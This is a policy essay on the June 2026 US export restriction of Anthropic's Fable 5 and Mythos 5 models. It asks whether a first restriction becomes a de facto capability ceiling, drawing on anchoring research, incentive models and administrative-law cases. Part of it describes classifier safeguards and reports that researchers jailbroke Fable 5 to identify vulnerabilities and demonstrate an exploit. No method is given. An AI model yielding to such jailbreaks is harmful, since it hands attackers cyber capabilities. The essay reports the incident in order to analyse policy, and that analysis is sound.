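# Does the first official restriction of a dangerous AI model set a ceiling for later models?

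## The June 2026 restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce eased the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

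An order like this is a first determination, meaning the first official decision to restrict a new kind of item because of what it can do. Governments have made such decisions about drugs, encryption software and research on dangerous pathogens, and some shaped policy for decades. With AI, the worry is that the first restricted model sets a de facto ceiling, a capability level above which companies don't release models even though no law forbids it. New models overtake old ones within months, so a ceiling at the level of one 2026 model would soon keep most of the leading companies' new models from being released. Whether the June order could have set such a ceiling depends on exactly what Commerce decided, and there is little public information about that.

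### The models and their safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Training such a system produces its model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Anthropic's customers never hold the weights. They send prompts over the internet to machines that the company controls, which send back answers.

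Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, which are measures that limit users' access to a model's abilities. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it analyses past use for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's reply when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unblock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully jailbreak-proof, and it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would expose nothing dangerous.

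Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A claim about what "the model" can do may therefore refer to the weights or to the product with its safeguards, and much of the dispute in June arose because people used the term differently.

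### From the April warning to the lifting of the controls

In April, Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to chosen organisations that could use it to patch their systems (Masnick, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, 2026). Officials took the warning seriously, perhaps more so than Anthropic intended. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". O'Brien quotes the remark in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) and traces officials' growing concern to that warning.

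On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3 he gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government.

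Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise not to license AI, because it leaves in place whatever powers Commerce already held under export law.

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one.

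According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein sets out, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it called the affair a misunderstanding. Both sides agree that the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, late on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.

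More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff talked with officials for the next two weeks, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the ban on Fable 5, the heavily safeguarded version, in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, but only for users the government had approved.

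Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him and notes that nobody had explained what changed officials' minds. Anthropic's own account includes some possible reasons. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

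Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe described these commitments as conditions of Fable 5's return, and listed among them an agreement to coordinate future launches with the government. The model went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

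### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. It usually does this through published regulations and a public list of controlled items. It can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and they often come before broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

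BIS can also issue these letters without much of the usual review inside government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter.

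The other legal mechanism is the deemed-export rule, which treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick's order therefore applied to an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa as much as to a customer in Paris. A company can make a fair guess at a user's location from their internet connection, but not at their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a way to check.

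Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority to do this. Lutnick had cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns named countries, but the order covered Canadians and Danes. The law defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick never identified that item.

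A more basic difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider does not transfer technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

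Commerce could answer that access gradually releases the technology. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises that argument and finds it weak. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing compiled code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot a release of the underlying technology.

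Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". Model weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and almost no customers. A model's answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick named the models in his order without specifying kinds of answer, so to defend it on this ground, Commerce would have had to show that Fable's filters were too weak to block the dangerous ones.

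Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether the act allowed the order. One of Legion's lawyers complained afterwards, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, that any company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Kessler has since acted as if the act does allow such orders. He told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay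 outside the voluntary process of the June executive order.

### How far it was a finding about capability

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. He gave no facts to support this fear, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy that Bloomberg had seen. He also could not have relied on the threshold in the executive order, because the agencies had until the start of August to write it and there was no official threshold on 12 June for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to have crossed.

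Kessler insisted in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. That may well be true, but S&P Global's report of the hearing includes no result from the evaluation. Without one, nobody outside government can tell which ability alarmed officials or how much of it they would have tolerated.

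How the restriction ended is better evidence of officials' reasons than anything they said. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic changed the classifiers around the model and made promises about the future, but it reported no change to the model itself. If Commerce had decided that a model this powerful must not be sold, better classifiers would not have resolved its objection. Officials seem to have acted because they no longer trusted the classifiers, though they would not have recalled a weak model for the same reason.

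Even that reading assumes the government acted in good faith, which some observers doubted. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In a parallel case, a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's models out of its supply chain, and the company has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

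Neither ruling concerned the export letter. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, although it had no such feud with the Pentagon. This is also evidence against the grudge theory. I think the motives were probably mixed, but we can't be sure from the record. If the decision depended partly on who the company was, later developers can infer less from it about where the line for their own models lies.

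### Two tests for a dangerous model

The dispute over facts rested on a disagreement about what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under an absolute-capability test, officials restrict a model if it has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Under a marginal-risk test, they restrict it only if it adds materially to what people can already do with other tools. To apply the marginal-risk test, officials need a baseline for judging the model's risk, often an earlier model called a reference model.

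Anthropic defended itself with a marginal-risk argument, which it supported by running the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon work, also found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

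This is strong evidence about what the jailbreak produced, but weaker evidence about what another jailbreak might produce. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 runs on the same weights. An official could therefore accept all of Anthropic's comparisons and still worry that the next bypass would expose more of the model's capabilities. Anthropic replies that this one exposed nothing unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which offers some reassurance. The result of the marginal-risk test therefore depends on whether one compares the answers the jailbreak produced or the model that a complete failure of the safeguards would expose.

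Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for both tests. Controlling something that is already available everywhere burdens American firms and their allies and denies a determined adversary very little. But nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may get it too late. I find his practical point the most persuasive. To apply the marginal-risk test, officials need current and detailed knowledge of what every other model in the world can do, while for the absolute test they need to examine only one model. Agencies short of expertise will tend to use the absolute test because they can run it, whether or not anybody has argued for it.

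The executive order also leans toward an absolute threshold. Trump told the agencies to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set a threshold. The published text does not require them to consider what rival or older models can already do, though the classified process may include such a comparison. The two approaches diverge over time, because ordinary models improve past a fixed threshold, while the bar in a marginal-risk test rises with the capabilities of models already on the market.

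### What a first determination can leave behind

A restriction can still have effects after it ends. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because a government may end one and keep another.

- A *level* is a capability limit that later models may not exceed. An example would be a rule that no model goes on general sale if it can write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws.
- A *category* is a class of restricted items. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create one by placing AI models of concern under a holding entry in its control list, where every developer could see it.
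- A *procedure* is a review process, such as the 30 days of government access before release in Executive Order 14409.
- A *burden* is a duty on the applicant to prove safety. A developer carries one if officials may keep its model off the market until it has shown that the safeguards work, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

The June letter did not set a level above which models would be restricted, and Commerce published no category for such models when it withdrew the controls. The restriction may still have changed procedure. From 30 June Anthropic needed no export licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, yet it announced that day that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners should get the model. If companies seek approval before release when no law requires it, that is de facto licensing, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model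 disappear* had declared soon after the shutdown that such a regime already existed. That conclusion was hasty, because Anthropic had been voluntarily limiting access to Mythos since April, and some of its apparent deference to Washington may be the same caution it showed then.

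## The case that a first restriction becomes a ceiling

The June order set no capability limit and is no longer in force, so it could hold back later models only by influencing the officials who judge them and the companies that decide whether to release them. If the order made these officials and companies more cautious, it could start a precedent ratchet, a pattern in which a restriction is easy to extend to new cases and hard to withdraw. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

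### Anchoring on the first case

People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the number, adjust away from it and stop too early.

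An official judging a new AI model needs a starting point, and the obvious one is the model the government has already pulled. If officials then adjust too little, the limit on later models will stay near the abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if safeguards and cyber defences have improved a great deal.

Judges and lawyers resemble regulators more than Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers did. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Participants chose a sum of damages or a prison term in a case, some after seeing an anchor, which is a number such as the plaintiff's demand. On average, people who saw an anchor gave answers 0.58 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary) closer to it than people who saw none. The average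 gap between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations.

Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this, the two figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. Even at 0.40, about two-thirds of the people who saw a high number would give an answer above the average for people who saw no number. Numbers irrelevant to the case still affected the verdicts. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

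Bystranowski and colleagues included only studies in which people chose an amount of money or time, whereas an official who reviews a model says yes or no. Lutnick's order also set no numerical limit to anchor on. The best evidence that anchoring could affect a release decision comes from *Anchoring Legal Standards* (2016), in which Feldman, Schurr and Teichman tested how people interpret a vague legal standard after seeing an anchor. Anchors shifted the interpretations of experienced lawyers as well as students, including when participants gave a yes-or-no judgement. Commerce can require an export licence on the basis of "unacceptable risk", which is a similarly vague standard.

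It is less clear whether an anchor can affect a judgement about something measured in different units. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) reported that it can. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) analysed 2,601 effects and found that anchoring shrank or vanished when the anchor and the judgement concerned different dimensions. It was also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate, as officials presumably do. The average effect across all the studies was still large, about 0.83 standard deviations.

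Officials who decide one case after another sometimes alternate between approving and rejecting. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Loan officers in India and baseball umpires also tended to alternate, apparently because they didn't expect long runs of similar cases. The effect was stronger when successive cases were alike. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because asylum judges hear hundreds of cases and have some idea of the normal mix, while an official who has judged three or four AI models has none. Still, it is a reason not to assume that one refusal makes the next more likely.

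Anchoring probably matters most when officials have to write down a number. Mythos 5's score on some test would have been a natural starting point for the threshold in Executive Order 14409, but the threshold is classified, so nobody outside government can check whether it was used. A written limit can also pull decisions upwards. Some legislatures cap damages to hold awards down, but Bystranowski and colleagues found that such caps act as strong anchors and may raise some awards. Similarly, a capability limit might encourage officials to approve anything below it.

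### Unequal blame

Officials' incentives are a stronger reason to expect a ceiling. If an official approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network, journalists and congressional committees will ask who approved it. If the official blocks a model that would have been harmless, the losses are real but hard to see, because they are products nobody built and software flaws nobody found. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulators, who face more anger over a harmful drug they approved than over a useful one they delayed.

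A little algebra shows how a first restriction could make this worse. Suppose an official thinks a model has a probability *p* of causing serious harm. Let *A* be the cost to the official of approving a harmful model, and *B* the cost to the official of blocking a harmless one. Approving the model has an expected cost of *pA*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. The official does better to block when

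*pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

With invented values of *A* = 9 and *B* = 1, the official blocks any model with more than a 10% chance of causing serious harm. After the government restricts a model for the first time, the official can't claim that nobody foresaw the danger if a similar model later does damage. If this raises *A* to 19, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%.

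If a model has a 7% chance of causing serious harm, then before the first restriction the expected loss is 0.63 from approving it and 0.93 from blocking it, so the official approves it. After the restriction, the model and the estimates of its danger are the same, but the expected loss from approving it rises to 1.33 while the loss from blocking it stays at 0.93, so the official blocks it.

| Situation | *A* | *B* | Official blocks above | Decision on a 7% model |
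|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first restriction | 9 | 1 | 10% | Approve |
| After it | 19 | 1 | 5% | Block |
| After it, with protests over blocking | 19 | 1.5 | 7.3% | Approve |

Blocking at 5% is also right for the public if an attack would harm it 19 times as much as a needless block. But *A* and *B* are the official's own losses, which can change when the public's haven't.

The last row of the table shows that the 7% model is approved again if the downsides of blocking rise even modestly. Those downsides were quite visible in June. O'Brien quoted Stamos as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on a bipartisan AI bill, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, an open letter from security researchers,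 accused the government of "actively harming the overall security of the global software ecosystem" by taking the models away from defenders.

Later blocks may provoke less protest. Fable 5 was already on sale in June, so its users knew what they had lost. Under the executive order, officials can examine a model before its release, when it has no customers to complain. The developer can still object, as OpenAI did when it said the process used for GPT-5.6 shouldn't become the long-term default. But developers have a reason to temper their criticism, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next models.

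Nobody has measured *A* or *B* for the officials who review AI models, so the claim that the June order raised *A* is only a reasonable guess. The order might have lowered *A* if it led to a review process that lets officials share the blame with the experts who tested the model. The formula also limits risk, which limits capability only if more capable models are riskier. Good safeguards can keep a more capable model from being riskier, as Anthropic's new classifier seems to have done for Fable 5. If officials became more cautious, developers might spend more on safeguards while capabilities kept rising.

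### Judging by resemblance

Officials might also misjudge *p* itself by asking how much a new model resembles the one they restricted. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut representativeness. In one experiment they describe, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers, because they judged by how much each person sounded like an engineer and ignored the proportions. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they were given a sketch with no useful information, they ignored them again and put the chance at 50%.

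An official could make the same mistake with a new model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos 5 does. The resemblance is easy to see, but the official needs to know how often models with such abilities, and with safeguards as good as the new model's, have led to serious harm. Vivid memories make the problem worse, since people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily recall examples. Tversky and Kahneman mention drivers who pass an overturned car and for a while think accidents more likely. After June, officials could easily picture an attacker using a jailbroken model, which might raise their estimates of *p* just as the fear of blame lowered the line for blocking.

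A finding that a new model is about as dangerous as an earlier one is a reason to approve it if the earlier model is on open sale, but a reason to refuse it if the government restricted the earlier model. Leading companies' new models are usually at least as capable as their predecessors, so nearly all of them would fail a comparison with a restricted model. If officials made that comparison often enough, the restriction would become a de facto ceiling. This argument lost much of its force when Commerce let Fable 5 return, because developers can now cite Fable 5 as a model the government approved.

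In *The Path Dependence of the Law*, the law scholar Clayton Gillette gives another reason officials might miss such changes. He argues that judges have less need to justify a decision that follows precedent as long as they see nothing new in the case, which arguably discourages them from detecting new conditions. Similarly, an official who thinks of a new model as "another Mythos" may not look closely at its classifiers.

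### How single decisions add up

Companies may end up following a rule that no official meant to write. Three days after the June order, Hoefer argued that when a technology is new, governments often start with individual enforcement decisions because events move faster than formal rulemaking. Each decision becomes a precedent, and in time "the accumulated precedents begin to function like a rule".

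An agency that writes a regulation usually has to publish a draft and invite comments from the people affected. It can settle the same questions through a series of letters to companies without anyone proposing an answer in public. Hoefer thinks this was already happening with the choice between an absolute-capability test and a marginal-risk test. CAISI was testing advanced models before June, so the government had at least some ability to measure what they could do, but it had no published standard for which results would lead to which restrictions.

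Without such a standard, a company has to guess the rule from earlier cases. A cautious company would stay well below whatever officials last objected to, or ask them before releasing anything. Hoefer points out that almost every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so if officials settled on an absolute test by default, few new models would clearly fall outside it.

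*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes a similar argument about the administration's actions since April. Its author, Adam Conner, writes, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Conner accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. He objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so other developers' best guide is still how officials have treated earlier models.

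This argument is more convincing for a lasting procedure than for a lasting limit on capabilities. Approvals set precedents, just as refusals do. By mid-July the government had ended the controls on Anthropic's models and, according to press reports, permitted a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A lawyer who studied those decisions would probably advise a client to talk to the government early, but would have little reason to say that any particular capability was off limits.

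### Path dependence in law

Legal scholars have a more general theory of why early decisions last, called path dependence. An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on how it was reached, so the same events in a different order could have produced a different outcome. *Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway, 2001) distinguishes three strands of the theory, with roots in economics, biology and rational choice theory.

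The economic strand concerns increasing returns, in which each use of an arrangement makes the next one easier or more valuable, so people may keep it even when they could have had a better one. Suppose government testers build their evaluations around the Mythos hacking skills that alarmed officials, and companies hire staff to prepare for those evaluations. Switching standards would waste much of that work. The biological strand compares legal change to evolution, in which new forms develop from old ones and long stable periods can separate short bursts of change. On this view, a review system that began as a response to one cyber model might stay focused on cyberattacks long after other dangers had become more serious.

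Sequencing, the strand from rational choice theory, concerns the order in which a group considers its options. Imagine three officials who must choose between blocking a model, releasing it to approved partners and releasing it to everyone. They rank the options as follows:

- The first official wants to block it, and would choose partners over everyone.
- The second wants to release it to partners, and would choose everyone over a block.
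- The third dislikes the government choosing a company's customers. This official wants to release it to everyone, and would choose a block over partners.

By majority vote, blocking the model beats releasing it only to partners, partner-only release beats release to everyone, and release to everyone beats blocking. No option beats both of the others, so the order of voting decides the result. If the officials first vote between partner-only release and release to everyone, partner-only release wins and then loses to blocking. If they first vote between release to everyone and blocking, release to everyone wins and then loses to partner-only release. Once they treat the result as a precedent and stop reopening the question, the order in which they happened to vote determines later policy.

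Hathaway wrote about common-law systems, in which courts generally have to follow earlier rulings. Commerce is freer to depart from its earlier decisions, and no court ruled on the June order. The increasing-returns argument doesn't depend on a duty to follow precedent, so it applies best to AI models.

Path dependence can also preserve a lenient decision. If Commerce had left Fable 5 unrestricted in June, that decision might have lasted just as long. The case for a ceiling therefore needs another reason why restrictions would outlast approvals. The best candidate is that officials are blamed more for harmful approvals than for needless blocks. If they turn out to be blamed as much for needless blocks, most of the case for a ceiling fails.

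### What developers learn about giving warnings

The June order may also have affected how openly developers talk about danger. Sacks complained that Amodei's April warning had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, although he granted that it had some truth. Other developers could conclude that describing a model as dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it. They could avoid that without lying, by running fewer tests for dangerous abilities or describing the same results in milder words.

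Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about *p*. If they suspect that companies play down the danger, they will add a safety margin to every estimate. An official with a 5% line might treat a developer's honest estimate of 4% as if it were 8%, and block the model. Candid developers would then face stricter treatment because officials distrust other companies, and would have even less reason to be candid.

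Staying silent is also risky, however. OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring stock-market listings in June, and investors may sue a company that sells shares while hiding a serious risk. Outsiders may also discover what a company leaves out. The Amazon report would have damaged Anthropic's reputation far more if Anthropic had never disclosed how capable the underlying model was.

Sacks also criticised Anthropic for giving around 50 companies access to Mythos without consulting officials, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an episode of the podcast he co-hosts. One of the companies was SK Telecom, a South Korean operator with suspected links to China. A developer that took both of his complaints seriously would tell officials more in private and the public less. The government might then be better informed, but organisations that were not approved partners would no longer get warnings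 like the one in April that attackers might soon have similar tools.

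## The case that a first restriction fades

The June order lasted only 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That fits the forecast that a first restriction loses force as officials change their minds, rivals catch up and its drawbacks grow, which is the opposite of the precedent ratchet. One quick reversal is weak evidence of a general pattern, but there are reasons to expect more reversals.

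### How an American agency changes course

Unlike common-law courts, US agencies don't have to follow their own earlier decisions, but they must explain a change. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has applied that test to agencies that reversed themselves on car safety, swearing on television and immigration.

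In 1977 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, expecting airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that owners could easily detach for good. The department's safety agency withdrew the rule because it decided that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might bring little benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), finding that doubts about detachable belts didn't justify giving up on airbags. The justices accepted that agencies don't make rules "to last forever", but they required a reasoned analysis for withdrawing one.

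The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated swearwords on television, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent. Broadcasters argued that an agency should face a heavier burden when it changes its mind. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for a lawful new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people rely heavily on the old policy.

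In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the department for ending DACA without considering how far people had come to depend on it. The programme protected about 700,000 people from deportation and let them work; all had come to the country as children. The department could have decided that other concerns mattered more, but it had to weigh that dependence. It had also failed to consider keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. A new secretary offered further reasons nine months later, but the Court refused to count them because the department hadn't given them when it acted.

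By these standards, an agency could lift a limit on AI models fairly easily. It would have to say what had changed, such as better safeguards, and support any finding that contradicted an earlier one. Few people build a business on a model being unavailable, so reliance on the limit would seldom stop the agency from lifting it. Legion LegalTech, by contrast, had built its software on Fable 5, so reliance protects an approval better than it protects a ban. But Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) summarises a 2025 case in which the justices held that a guess about how leniently an agency will enforce the law is not a serious reliance interest. A developer that merely expected officials to leave its model alone would therefore probably get little help from a court.

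Lutnick didn't have to meet even these standards. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's work under the 2018 export control act from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking and court review. Commerce could therefore withdraw the June order, or impose another, without a reasoned analysis. The three cases would matter more if Congress set up a licensing system for AI models without that exemption.

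Regulators who are free to change course can tighten a restriction as readily as they can loosen it. After its first court victory over indecency, in 1978, the FCC promised to enforce the ban narrowly. It broadened its enforcement in 1987 and again in 2004, and the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing wrong with moving in steps. The car-safety rule, by contrast, moved in both directions. Over about 60 official notices, regulators imposed it, amended it, withdrew it, reinstated it and withdrew it again.

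AI policy has so far looked more like the car-safety rule. According to Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Just Security quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the same department issued the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

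### Harm that would happen anyway

Officials may also lose their reason for a restriction when other tools can do the same damage. In the earlier formula, an official blocks a model when *p* is above *B*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* and *B* are the official's costs of a harmful approval and a needless block. That formula ignores what attackers could use instead. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would happen anyway through other tools. A block then prevents harm with probability *p*(1 − *s*), and otherwise it achieves nothing. If people blame the official only for harm that a block would have prevented, the official does better to block when

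*p*(1 − *s*) > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

Take the model with a 7% chance of causing serious harm, which the official blocked after the first restriction had lowered the line to 5%. If *s* is 0.6, the added risk is 0.07 × 0.4, or 2.8%. That is well below 5%, so the official approves the model. Riskier models need a larger *s* before the official will approve them:

| Chance of serious harm, *p* | *s* needed with a 10% line | *s* needed with a 5% line |
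|---|---|---|
| 7% | none | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

For any one ability, *s* tends to rise as other developers catch up. Foreign encryption products weakened the case for American export limits in a similar way. But when a model can do something new, *s* for that ability is near zero on the day the developer finishes the model. If rivals need six months to match each new model, officials who take *s* into account might hold every new model back for about six months. They would keep raising the limit, but it would still restrict the leading companies.

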